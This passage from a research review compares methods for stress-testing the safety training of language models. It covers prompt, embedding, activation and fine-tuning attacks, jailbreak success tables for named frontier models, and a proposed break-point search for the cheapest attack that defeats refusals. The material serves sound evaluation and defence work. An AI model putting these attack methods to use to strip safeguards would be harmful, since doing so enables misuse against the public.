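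Che and colleagues then used principal component analysis to estimate how many different things the eleven attacks were measuring. This method summarizes the differences between models using a few weighted combinations of attacks. Three combinations explained 89% of the variation, compared with about 27% if the attacks had been unrelated and equally variable. They take this to mean that different attacks exploit related mechanisms.

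That may be right, but the 89% is weaker evidence for it than it appears. The analysis centred each attack's results without putting them on a common scale, so the attacks whose results varied most dominate, and fine-tuning moved the scores far more than prompts did. The largest component mainly separates the two biology fine-tuning attacks from the other nine, which is evidence against using a latent-space attack to predict the effects of fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues also found embedding attacks comparatively mild on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is another reason not to skip fine-tuning attacks when testing a model before an open-weight release.

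Other prompt attacks predict today's prompt attacks better than activation attacks do. The five input-space attacks had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 with one another and generally weaker correlations with tampering attacks. An evaluator without enough compute for GCG could therefore run BEAST instead of attacking activations. Che and colleagues reply that future prompt attacks may not resemble present ones as closely as GCG resembles AutoPrompt. If so, an attack that works differently, such as one on activations, might reveal weaknesses that every present prompt attack misses.

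### A secret attack

To test that reply, the researchers needed attacks that most of the team had never seen. Team members who worked at AISI ran its unpublished prompt attacks on the 65 models without giving their colleagues access to the attacks. The better fine-tuning attack matched or beat AISI's attacks on 60 models, so the bound failed for five of the 65, compared with one of 65 before.

The correlations weakened too. The success of pruning and of fine-tuning on encyclopedia text still clearly correlated with the success of the secret attacks, but Che and colleagues no longer claim this for perturbed embeddings or activations. So latent-space attacks were not the best predictors on the strictest test so far. Neither pruning nor fine-tuning on encyclopedia text targets hazardous knowledge. They may work as proxies because they measure how easily a small disturbance undoes the suppression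 of that knowledge, though nobody has tested that explanation.

AISI also had a separate test of biology knowledge. Success on the public quiz after tampering did little to predict results on AISI's test, once Che and colleagues controlled for the tendency of models good at one to be good at the other. Pruning and harmless fine-tuning were again partial exceptions. An evaluator who wants to predict how much a model would help with laboratory work, for example, should probably measure the proxy on laboratory questions.

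### How much tampering results improved prediction

Che and colleagues next tested whether an evaluator who has run only a few attacks could estimate the worst that any prompt could do. They fitted linear regressions to predict the highest gain from any input-space attack, including AISI's. To simulate evaluating a model trained by an unknown method, they held out all versions produced by one unlearning method, fitted the regression to the rest, and tested it on the held-out versions. They repeated this for each method.

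The best regression using three input-space attacks as predictors explained 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). When the predictors could also include tampering attacks, the best R² rose modestly, to 0.82.

Even this result may overstate how much tampering attacks help with prediction. The 0.82 comes from a search over every set of three attacks, including sets with only input-space attacks, so it could not have been lower than 0.77. With one input-space attack held out, the other five form only ten sets of three. Adding six tampering attacks raises the number to 165, so the search had many more chances to find a set that fitted well by luck. Che and colleagues argue instead that the experiment understates the benefit. GCG and AutoPrompt were the two most effective input-space attacks and correlate at 0.88, so a regression that includes one can easily predict the other, whereas a truly new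 attack would be harder to predict. Both arguments are reasonable, and we can't tell from the data which effect is larger.

The five most accurate sets of three attacks each contained at least one tampering attack. Three sets contained LoRA fine-tuning and two contained an embedding attack, but none contained the attack on the fifth layer's activations. When the goal was to predict the average success of prompt attacks instead of the worst case, adding tampering results didn't consistently help.

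### Nine models trained to refuse

Unlearning is a special case, so Che and colleagues repeated the work on nine existing versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Eight were meant to refuse harmful requests, and the ninth, an "uncensored" model, had been trained to comply with everything. The fine-tuning bound held for all but the uncensored model, which had no refusals left to remove.

The study found no clear correlation between tampering attacks and ordinary prompt attacks, but its nine models are too few to show much. With nine models, two unrelated attacks would have a correlation above 0.67 or below -0.67 about 5% of the time. Three components explained 96% of the variation, but a high figure was likely because nine models can differ from their average in at most eight independent ways.

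Cascade, an unpublished multi-turn attack from the company Haize Labs, gave a different result. Tampering attacks correlated well with it, but fine-tuning did not generally exceed it. In this case, a tampering attack could help predict how well a strong prompt attack would do, but could not give an upper bound. An evaluator who assumed that the 64-out-of-65 result for unlearning also held for refusals would have set the bound too low.

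### Plain requests as a proxy

Beyer and colleagues tested 33 open models, focusing on refusals. For each of 300 harmful requests, they ran six attacks that together produced 727 prompts. They counted a request as a success if at least one prompt drew an answer that two automatic judges both rated harmful. They made more than 7 million attempts in total.

They compared the results with three faster proxies. Plain prompting sends the harmful request with no disguise. Prefilling starts the model's reply with agreeable words and lets the model continue. The third is an embedding attack. The full set of attacks took about 1,731 seconds per request on one high-end GPU, against 5 seconds for the embedding attack and 1 second for each of the others. For 300 requests, the full set would take about 144 hours, the embedding attack 25 minutes, and each of the others 5 minutes.

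The plain requests ranked the models best. Across different families of models, the rank correlation with the full set of attacks was 0.94. The other two proxies scored 0.90 and 0.79, and the lower figure presumably belongs to prefilling, which Beyer and colleagues judge to be generally the worst of the three. They also report Kendall's τ, another measure of order, which converts into the share of pairs of models that the proxy places correctly:

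share of pairs in the right order = (1 + τ) / 2

For plain requests τ was 0.83, so about 92% of pairs were in the right order. The other proxies managed about 87% and 81%.

Embedding attacks gave a better straight-line fit than plain requests, with a correlation of up to 0.87. Among versions of Llama 3, the linear correlation for plain requests was only 0.62. Plain requests can't fit as well because nearly all of the models refuse nearly all of them. They generally succeeded less than 5% of the time unless the full set of attacks broke the model almost every time. A rate of 2% may correctly place a model between two others, but it is useless as an estimate of how often a determined attacker would succeed.

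With fewer than 50 requests, the embedding attack ranked models better than plain prompting did. Suppose one model complies with 1% of plain requests and another with 3%. With 50 requests, there is a 13% chance that both models refuse all of them and appear equally safe. With 300, that chance is almost zero. An embedding attack succeeds more often, so fewer requests are enough to separate the models. Beyer and colleagues expect plain prompting to need more requests as models become more robust.

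This result weakens the case for perturbing activations. In this study, 300 plain requests ranked the models at least as well as an attack that needs the model's internals, and anyone with an account can send such requests to a closed model. The embedding attack is worth the extra effort when the evaluator has few requests or wants an estimated success rate. Beyer and colleagues don't test whether the embedding attack gives an upper bound.

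### Many models but few independent ones

Che and colleagues' 65 models provide less evidence than their number suggests, because all of them descend from one model and 64 come from eight training runs. The researchers acknowledge that the models are not independent data points and use p-values only as a rough guide. For a claim about new unlearning methods, the sample size is closer to eight than to 65. Even if the bound had held without exception for eight unrelated methods, it might still fail for up to 31% of new ones, at 95% confidence.

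Using versions from the same run can also create a correlation by itself. An attack has nothing to restore in an early version that still scores 68% on the quiz, but has more than 40 points to recover in a late version that scores 26%. Two attacks with nothing else in common would both do better on the late version. Che and colleagues reduce this effect by giving less weight to versions that have unlearned little, but they don't remove it, because the remaining versions still differ in how much they have lost.

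Roughly a third of Beyer and colleagues' 33 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that they had trained themselves. Even if all the models were unrelated, the margin of error would run from about 0.88 to 0.97 for the rank correlation of 0.94, and from about 0.81 to 0.95 for the one of 0.90. So plain requests may not rank models better than embedding attacks do, but it would be hard to argue that they rank them much worse.

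Both studies use known attacks to imitate unknown ones. Beyer and colleagues' six attacks date from 2023 and 2024, and four of Che and colleagues' five are from those years or earlier. Che and colleagues also tried putting many examples before the question and translating the question, but left both attacks out because neither worked on their models. Prompts filled with examples are among the attacks that a small perturbation of a short request is least likely to imitate, so leaving them out meant the proxy was not tested where it seems weakest.

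### Evidence from 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated either study on frontier models, and the developers of closed models have not published such comparisons. Hossain and colleagues left the embedding attack out of their tests on larger models. Several studies from 2026 are still relevant to at least one of the three claims.

An embedding attack that breaks every model can't be used to rank them. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that unrestricted embedding attacks succeeded essentially every time against all the defences it compared. To tell the defences apart, the researchers let the attacker control only some of the numbers in each embedding, such as 112 out of 3,584, and made it ignore very small gradients. The successful unrestricted attacks had hardly changed the length or direction of the embeddings, so a limit on perturbation size would have had to be extremely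 tight to weaken them. The ranking may therefore depend on how the evaluator weakens the attack.

For frontier models, the closest parallel to Beyer and colleagues' work uses only prompts. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built jailbreaks from 67 known techniques. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen with expert guidance. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five dangerous fields.

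| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert-guided combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Random search ranked the weaknesses of Grok and Gemini across five fields much as expert-guided attacks did, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between the two sets of success rates. But it greatly underestimated how often the expert-guided attacks would succeed. The share of universal jailbreaks rose from 6% with random search to 77% with expert guidance for Grok, and from 2% to 46% for Gemini. Timm and colleagues conclude that the experts improved attacks on the same weaknesses instead of finding new ones. However, the experts worked with the same 67 techniques, which makes agreement likely, and the correlation is based on ten results from only two models. The test also left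 out attacks that adapt to the model's responses.

The zeros in the last two rows separate Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from the other models but not from each other, which is a problem for any mild proxy. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports the same problem with a family of fixed jailbreaks, which succeeded close to 0% of the time on both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A single attempt at persuasion succeeded 0.42% of the time on Fable 5 and 3.00% on Opus 4.8, a sevenfold difference that the fixed jailbreaks could not have shown. On Fable 5.1, it succeeded 7.63% of the time. The strongest attack also varied by model.

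*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) tested 30 attacks on ten models and found similarly uneven results. Every attack succeeded at least half the time against GPT-3.5-Turbo, so almost any proxy would have ranked it near the bottom. Some newer models resisted most of the attacks but failed badly against a few. A proxy that tracks average success would rate such a model as robust, even though an attacker would need only one of the attacks that work. In *SoK*, a review of jailbreak research, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) add that two attacks with similar success rates may exploit different weaknesses. A developer could then improve a model's score on the proxy by fixing the weakness it exploits, while leaving the model just as vulnerable to the other attack.

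*TERM* (2026) plotted how one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changes the activations when the model processes different kinds of jailbreak. The changes for jailbreaks were spread over several regions and overlapped with those for harmless prompts. The researchers treat the plots as qualitative evidence only. If the pattern is real, perturbing activations in a single direction cannot imitate every jailbreak, although an attack that searches in many directions still might.

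These results suggest that a proxy is most reliable for separating very weak models from fairly strong ones, which is where it matters least. They don't refute the two 2025 studies, because none of the results comes from an experiment that perturbed activations and then checked the outcome against new prompts.

### What would count as a fair test

A fair test would fix the prediction before anyone knows the result. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) came close to this at OpenAI, for a different purpose, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways by having it continue real conversations from an earlier model. They registered their hypotheses and froze the forecasts before looking at the results, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

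Across GPT-5.4 and two earlier releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, and the worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. A test of latent-space attacks also needs a simple baseline for comparison, and plain harmful requests are the obvious candidate.

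Williams and colleagues also tested prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the actual rate of a type of forbidden content changed by at least half, these prompts predicted whether it rose or fell only 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the ordinary conversations. Difficult prompts are therefore useful for finding failures, but these predicted changes in how often failures occur little better than chance. Proxy attacks could also predict poorly, since evaluators choose them for their power and not for their resemblance to what attackers will do.

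The attacks used to check the prediction should be newly invented. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), a study of defences for models that read images, added four attacks six and a half weeks after its researchers had finished the defence. That stopped them from choosing the held-out attacks to suit their results. But they took the four from existing literature, so the attacks were new only to the experiment. All four also used images, whereas most of the earlier attacks used text. The researchers therefore compared them separately with two earlier image attacks, to avoid confusing the effect of a new attack with the effect of a different kind of input.

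For tampering, suppose an evaluator takes 30 models from 15 developers and publishes their results under an embedding attack, a short fine-tuning attack and 300 plain requests. A separate team then waits six months and runs whichever prompt attacks have appeared in the meantime. The evaluator could register one prediction for each claim, with thresholds like these:

| Claim | Prediction registered in advance | Result that would count against it |
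|---|---|---|
| Correlation | For at least 24 models, the success rate of the new attacks lies within 10 points of a stated estimate | The estimates are no closer than ones based on plain requests |
| Ranking | The embedding attack puts at least 90% of pairs in the right order | Plain requests do as well or better |
| Upper bound | Fine-tuning does at least as much damage as every new attack on at least 29 models | The bound fails for two or more models, or holds only because it is close to 100% for all of them |

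Thirty models would still leave wide margins of error, and several from one developer may have had the same training. The evaluator should therefore report how accurate the prediction is for each developer as well as overall.

A proxy can also stop working once developers know about it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) chooses attacks in tiers, partly to discourage developers from tuning their models to a known list. But it draws those attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so developers can find many of them anyway. An embedding attack is even easier to prepare for, since latent adversarial training already uses similar perturbations. Results from models trained before a proxy became popular can't show whether it still works afterwards, so the 30 models would have to include some whose developers knew the proxy would be used to test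 them.

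## Finding the point at which safety behaviour breaks

If an attack breaks every model, the result doesn't show which models are more robust. Evaluators can instead rank models by break point, the smallest attack budget that breaks each one. To find it, they can run a reverse stress test, in which they specify the failure first and then look for the least demanding attack that causes it. They don't have to decide in advance how strong the attack should be.

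### From the failure back to the budget

The evaluator begins by defining the failure. For a model trained to refuse, it might be an average harmfulness score of at least 0.4 on a fixed set of requests. The evaluator also sets a minimum retained capability, so that a wrecked model doesn't count as a successful attack, and chooses which parts of the attack budget to vary, such as training steps or the number of examples. The search then looks for the smallest budget b that satisfies

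H(b) ≥ τ and C(b) ≥ (1 − λ) × C(0)

Here H(b) is the harmfulness score after an attack with budget b, τ is the threshold, C is accuracy on a general test, and λ is the largest share of that accuracy the attacker would accept losing. Once the search has found b, the evaluator estimates how much money, data, skill and time the attack needs, and judges which attackers could supply them.

This search assumes only that at least as many people can carry out a small attack as a larger one of the same kind. Unlike a bank's reverse stress test, it doesn't require a probability distribution.

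### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes copies of a model for different numbers of steps. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Steps | Harmfulness score | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.09 | 60% |
| 8 | 0.21 | 59% |
| 16 | 0.48 | 57% |
| 32 | 0.71 | 50% |

If harmfulness is the only criterion, the break point is between 8 and 16 steps for a threshold of 0.4, and between 16 and 32 steps for a threshold of 0.5. Linear interpolation between the measurements gives estimates of about 14 and 17 steps, so the two break points may be much closer together than the ranges suggest.

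The score of 0.48 is also too close to 0.5 to show whether the model's true average is above or below the threshold. With 100 test requests and most responses scoring near 0 or 1, the standard error would be about 0.05. The evaluator would learn more from testing the 16-step model on extra requests than from training another copy.

For the lower threshold, the evaluator could try 12 steps next and keep halving the range. If harmfulness rises steadily, three runs, including the one at 12, would narrow the 8–16 range to a single step. Each length needs its own run, because a checkpoint from partway through a longer run would have followed a different learning-rate schedule. The extra precision wouldn't be useful here, since anyone who can afford 8 steps can afford 16. It would matter if the range were $30,000 to $70,000 and the scenario assumed a group with $50,000.

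The capability condition changes the result at the higher threshold of 0.5. If the attacker will accept a 10% loss, accuracy has to stay at 54% or above, which rules out the 32-step model and leaves no run in the table that meets both conditions. A run of about 20 steps might meet both, since the model could be harmful enough by then without having lost too much ability. If no run length works, this attack has no break point under the chosen definition, although an attacker who needs only one narrow skill might still accept the damaged model.

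### When repeated runs disagree

Two runs with the same budget can give different results, because the order of the examples and other random choices vary. Suppose one run in five reaches the threshold at 8 steps and four in five reach it at 16. An attacker who makes ten attempts at 8 steps has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once, so 8 steps is enough for a persistent attacker.

However, the shorter run does not necessarily require fewer steps overall. If a run of b steps succeeds with probability p, the attacker needs b/p steps on average, counting failed attempts, which is 40 steps for the short run and 20 for the longer one. An evaluator should therefore report the share of runs that break the model at each run length, along with any single break point.

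Averaging the runs can hide how well the most successful one worked. O'Brien and colleagues attacked each of their models four times, twice by retraining all the weights and twice with LoRA, and plotted the mean and standard deviation. The mean is a fair summary of the attack, but an attacker would keep the best of the four results.

### Two budgets make a boundary

When an attack has two limits, the break point becomes a boundary through the combinations of those limits. The next table extends the invented example by varying both the number of different harmful examples and the number of steps. The middle row repeats the earlier scores.

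| Different examples | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.78 |

With a threshold of 0.4, the model's safety behaviour breaks after 32 steps on 10 examples or 16 steps on 100. Neither attack is smaller, because the first needs more training and the second needs more data. The evaluator should report both, much as Hurlin and colleagues give a bank several scenarios that would cause it to fail.

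Which attack is cheaper depends on whether the attacker already has the examples. If each example costs $5 to write and each step costs 10 cents, the attack with 10 examples costs about $53 and the attack with 100 costs about $502. If the attacker already has the examples, the costs fall to $3.20 and $1.60, so the attack with 100 examples is cheaper.

An evaluator can trace the boundary without filling in the whole table, as long as adding examples or steps never weakens the attack. Starting with 10 examples and 32 steps, the evaluator tries fewer steps whenever the safety behaviour breaks and more examples whenever it doesn't. Here that takes five runs instead of twelve.

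Some parts of a budget, such as the choice of training data, have no natural order and so can't be plotted on an axis. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) gives an example with two harmless datasets. Fine-tuning the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, had almost no effect on its safety behaviour, and it still refused 97.8% of harmful requests. After the same recipe on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, it refused only 49.6%, which counts as a break if failure means refusing less than half the time.

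### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, mapped a boundary of this kind in the weights themselves. They chose a random direction, moved a model's weights along it in small increments, and tested the model on 80 harmful requests at each point. With θ for the original weights, d for the direction and α for the distance, they plotted

f(α) = S(θ + αd)

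where S is the attack success rate. They scaled d to the size of each layer's weights, so α = 0.1 changes every layer by a tenth of its size.

In four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, refusals persisted while the weights stayed close to their original values, then collapsed abruptly when the weights moved further from them. Peng and colleagues call the region where refusals persist a "safety basin". General ability declined more gradually. The basin was wider for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 than for the 7-billion-parameter version.

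*AsFT* (2025) gives a formal definition with two random directions. The basin is the set of distances (α, β), within chosen limits, for which

S(θ + αd₁ + βd₂) ≤ threshold

A reverse stress test looks for the two-dimensional boundary where safety behaviour breaks. If the behaviour changes steeply at this boundary, the choice of threshold matters less, because thresholds of 20% and 80% give nearly the same break point.

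Random directions are a poor model of an attacker, though. In a space with seven billion dimensions, two random directions are almost exactly perpendicular, and Peng and colleagues note that a random direction is also nearly perpendicular to the path fine-tuning takes. To see that path, they had to plot the line from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones, and they found that training on 100 harmful examples moved Llama 2 out of the basin. An attacker who chooses the direction may reach the edge much sooner than random changes do, so the basin's width along random directions is only an upper limit on the distance to failure.

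The measurements also count some broken models as unsafe. Peng and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the response contained no stock refusal phrase, so nonsense counted as a success. In their sample responses from Llama 2, the model wrote gibberish at α = −0.5 and 0.5, complied fluently with a harmful request at −0.25, and still refused at 0.25. They found that the text stayed fluent up to a distance of about 0.4 and that a safety classifier gave a similar basin, so the effect is probably real. A capability condition would still exclude the outermost part of the region they count as unsafe.

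### Whether the basin predicts the effect of fine-tuning

Peng and colleagues propose a score called VISAGE to measure the risk of fine-tuning a model beforehand. The score is the average of 100 minus the attack success rate, over distances from −0.5 to 0.5 in three random directions. To test it, they fine-tuned two models on small sets of harmful examples. The last four columns give attack success rates on 520 harmful requests.

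| Model | VISAGE | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 85.32 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.26 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

The model with the higher VISAGE score was slightly safer at every budget, as predicted, but two models are too few to establish a relationship. With a threshold of 50%, both had already broken at the smallest budget tested, 10 examples, so the experiment can't show which broke sooner. The paper also lists a second VISAGE score, 77.37, for the same version of Vicuna, so gaps of a few points between models may mean little.

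VISAGE averages over the whole range, so it measures the basin's depth as well as its width. Peng and colleagues suggest measuring width separately in future work. Width would be closer to a break point, because it gives the distance at which the model fails.

The basin can also disappear after further training. *HarmRLVR* (2025) measured the basin of a base model with an attack success rate of 2.5%, then measured it again after harmful training. Attack success rates rose across the whole range of random changes. Training by reward flattened the basin almost completely, more than supervised fine-tuning did. A measurement taken on a released model therefore doesn't apply to versions that other people train from it.

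### Which layers give way first

Gu and colleagues tested noise at every intermediate layer of 12 open models and found that successful attacks clustered around certain "fragile layers". Because the noise was as large as the activations, the results show where safety behaviour breaks, but not how small a disturbance would be enough to break it.

Counting a success whenever noise works in at least one layer gives the attacker an attempt at every layer. Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 layers, and if noise worked independently 10% of the time at each, it would work in at least one layer for 95% of requests. In practice, noise tends to work at several layers for the same requests, so the any-layer rate is inflated less than this. Gu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.8 between the any-layer rate and the rate at the most vulnerable layer, but part of that correlation is arithmetic, because the any-layer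 rate can never be the lower of the two.

The attack also worked more often on longer responses. Gu and colleagues added noise before every new token, and its effects accumulated. The budget therefore includes both the size of the noise and the number of tokens disturbed.

An evaluator could find break points by repeating this method with noise at 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the normal size of the activations. This would give a break point for each layer, and the lowest would be the model's break point for that kind of noise. Gu and colleagues used their layer measurements to train models against disturbances at the fragile layers, which made the models more robust without much loss of general ability. After such training, an evaluator would have to measure all the layers again, since a different layer may now be the weakest.

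### Models that did not break within the budget

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still resisted fine-tuning on biology texts after 10,000 steps, so their break point for that attack is higher by an unknown amount. The figure is less informative about other attacks, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a different kind of tampering would probably have recovered more of the filtered knowledge.

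Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breakers on a model trained on unfiltered data.

The results change when the attacker can also put information into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstract that contained the answer. Filtered models did well when they had the abstract, because filtering removes knowledge but not the ability to read. Circuit breakers made models worse at using the abstract. The table summarises the results.

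| Defence | Fine-tuning only | Abstract only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Circuit breakers | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Filtering and circuit breakers | Holds | Holds | Fails |

No defence survived fine-tuning and supplied text together, but testing the two separately would make the combined defence look sound. Banks can make the same mistake by stressing exchange rates and interest rates one at a time. It is less clear how much the defences' failure matters. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right text could simply read it, so the model may add little.

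The break point also depends on the test format. Latent-space attacks raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions, but not when the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attacks taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests. If so, an evaluator who used only multiple-choice questions would report a break point even though the model still lacked the filtered knowledge.

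Filtering training data may be much less effective for behaviour that doesn't require precise knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. We therefore can't use a budget of 10,000 steps for biology knowledge to estimate how long the same method would preserve refusals.

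### Searching for the most likely path to failure

Engineers who test aircraft systems and driverless cars have a similar problem, because almost any system fails under some sequence of events. For example, an oncoming driver can always swerve across the road too late for anyone to react. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) therefore search for the most likely path to failure.

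The system runs in a simulator, and a learning program plays the adversary. At each moment the program chooses a disturbance, such as a change in the wind or a manoeuvre by another pilot. Its objective is to

maximise p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(xₙ), provided that the run ends in failure

where p(x) is the probability of disturbance x in the circumstances. The program receives a bonus if the run ends in failure and a penalty if it doesn't. The penalty grows with the distance by which the system avoided failing, which tells the program when it is getting closer. At every step it also receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Two disturbances with a 10% chance each give a total of −4.6. One with a 90% chance followed by one with a 0.1% chance gives −7.0, so the program prefers the first path if both end in failure.

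Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when aircraft come too close. They counted a failure when two aircraft passed within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They ran 2,000 simulations for each of 100 encounters and found failures in 18 of the encounters. In several of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond.

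The probabilities came from a model built on radar records of real flights, but they didn't always match expert judgement. Lee and colleagues called one failure very rare in practice, although their model gave it about 12 times the probability of another failure they described.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) used the method on software that predicts an aircraft's path. It found more failures than the methods they compared it with, and those failures were more likely to occur.

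### Adaptive stress testing of language models

The published uses on language models change the input and leave the weights alone. *ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained one model to continue ordinary Reddit conversations in ways that led a second model to write unsafe text. The reward favoured text that the second model was itself likely to write. Against Llama-3.1 8B, the method succeeded about five times as often as earlier methods, using text that Llama was about twice as likely to write.

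Hardy and colleagues varied the weight on likelihood to plot a curve of success against plausibility. An evaluator of tampering would want the same kind of curve, with the attack budget in place of likelihood. However, the target models in the study had no safety training, so the results don't show how easily a likely prompt gets past refusals.

Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, tested language models as drivers in a highway simulator. They searched for combinations of hidden sensor readings, added noise and reworded prompts that made the model's decisions inconsistent or dangerous. Even in this small problem, testing all 240 possible prompt settings in 20 traffic situations, with five responses each, would take 24,000 responses and could cost more than $100. The search's reward treated the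 loss of any sensor as equally likely, though Chakraborty and colleagues note that a tester could penalise the rarer faults.

*ProbeLLM* (2026) applies a similar tree search to questions with known answers. It favours areas that have produced repeated failures or been little explored, so it maps a model's weaknesses without ranking them by likelihood. *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) rewrites prompts over several rounds to draw out false statements. According to the paper, success measures vulnerability under pressure, not how often the problem occurs in real use.

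Nobody seems to have applied adaptive stress testing to tampering. The main obstacle is assigning probabilities to an attacker's actions, which are chosen to cause failure, unlike the wind an aircraft encounters. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, write that an intentional attack "turns every parameter of nature into an attacker's choice".

Scoring attacks by the resources they use, instead of by their probability, avoids this problem. The program would choose a sequence of changes, such as another eight training steps or another 100 examples. It would lose reward for the resources each change uses and receive a bonus when the model fails. If the attack stops short, it would receive a penalty for the remaining gap between the harmfulness score and the threshold. Maximising the reward would lead the program towards the attack that breaks the model with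 the fewest resources, as long as the bonus is large enough.

The search could still be expensive. A flight simulator can run 2,000 encounters quickly, but 2,000 fine-tuning runs at $10 each would cost $20,000 per model. A small search over a few well-chosen methods is more realistic for most evaluators.

### Why the measured break point is too high

Every measured break point is an upper limit on the true one, because a smaller budget that the search missed might also break the model. In the 82 encounters where Lee and colleagues found no failure, they couldn't tell whether the aircraft were safe or the search had missed a failure.

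Better searches find failures that are easier to trigger. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced tree search with deep reinforcement learning and found more likely failures with less effort. In *Target-Aware Curation*, more than half of the average increase in severity came from the later rounds of rewriting, so stopping early would have made the models look considerably stronger.

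Harmfulness may also fall as the budget grows, as it did in Zloczower and colleagues' run on Qwen3-8B. An evaluator who tested only the final model could then conclude that its safety behaviour never broke, even if the model had crossed the threshold earlier in training. Peng and colleagues saw a similar effect when they made small random changes to model weights. Some jailbreak prompts stopped working, and one version of Vicuna became safer when tested without its system prompt. Evaluators should therefore test several budgets across the whole range before they start halving the range.

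A new attack method can lower the break point even though the model hasn't changed. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* reports that tampering without any fine-tuning remained effective when the attacker could try only a few configurations. A break point measured in training steps doesn't account for such an attack.

### Comparing break points across models and over time

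More searching tends to lower the measured break point, so a fair comparison uses the same methods and number of trials for every model. If one developer reports the lowest break point from 5 trials and another the lowest from 200, the second developer's model will tend to look weaker even if the two models are identical. The evaluator should still let the search choose settings separately for each model, because a learning rate that damages one may be too low to damage another.

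Break points are better compared as ratios than as differences, because ten extra steps double the work for an attacker who needed 10 but barely change it for one who needed 1,000. Dividing a defended model's break point by that of the same model without the defence also removes some of the effect of the model's size and the choice of test. If the undefended model breaks at 16 steps and the defended one at 160, the defence has multiplied the required training by ten. That increase may not exclude any attacker, since 160 steps may still cost less than a dollar.

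Models that survive the whole test need an entry such as "more than 10,000 steps". Recording them as 10,000 would understate their resistance and distort the mean. If three of five models break at 16, 40 and 200 steps and the other two are still intact at 10,000, the median is 200 no matter when those two would break.

To track progress over time, evaluators have to attack old models again with new methods. For example, if a developer releases model A one year and model B the next, evaluators have to test model A again with the new methods they use on model B.

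| | First year's attacks | Second year's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 200 steps | 50 steps |
| Model B | Not tested | 80 steps |

Attacking model A again with the newer attacks shows that model B is the stronger of the two and that the attacks have improved. Comparing each model's result from its own year would wrongly suggest that resistance had fallen from 200 steps to 80. For a fixed model and a fixed definition of failure, the smallest number of steps known to cause failure can never rise, because an attack that worked last year still works on the same weights.

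Lee and colleagues developed a version of their method that runs two systems in parallel and looks for the most likely events that cause one to fail while the other stays safe. They used it to look for situations in which ACAS X failed and the older system, TCAS, did not. A developer could adapt this search to rank attacks by the resources they require instead of their probability, and look for the least demanding attack that breaks a new model but not its predecessor. This would catch a new weakness even if the overall break point had gone up.

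## Who sets the scenarios and what a result should decide

The evaluator who runs a tampering test often also chooses the attacker's budget, the number of trials, the test requests and the threshold for failure. Whoever makes these choices can largely determine the result before the first attack.

### Developers, auditors and government institutes

Developers know the most about their own models, including what they filtered out of the training data and which attacks they struggled to stop. They can also afford the largest tests. But they usually want to release the model, so even an honest team can stop looking for stronger attacks once its defence has survived one that seems reasonable. Banks also chose their own stress scenarios before 2007, and they mostly chose mild ones.

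An outside auditor has less reason to want the model to pass, unless the developer pays for the audit and can hire someone else next time. Outside auditors also lack knowledge of the model. They often get only a few days and an account for sending prompts, which doesn't let them tamper with the model at all.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a measure of testing effort that would expose this problem:

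weighted hours = sum over testers of (hours × independence × access)

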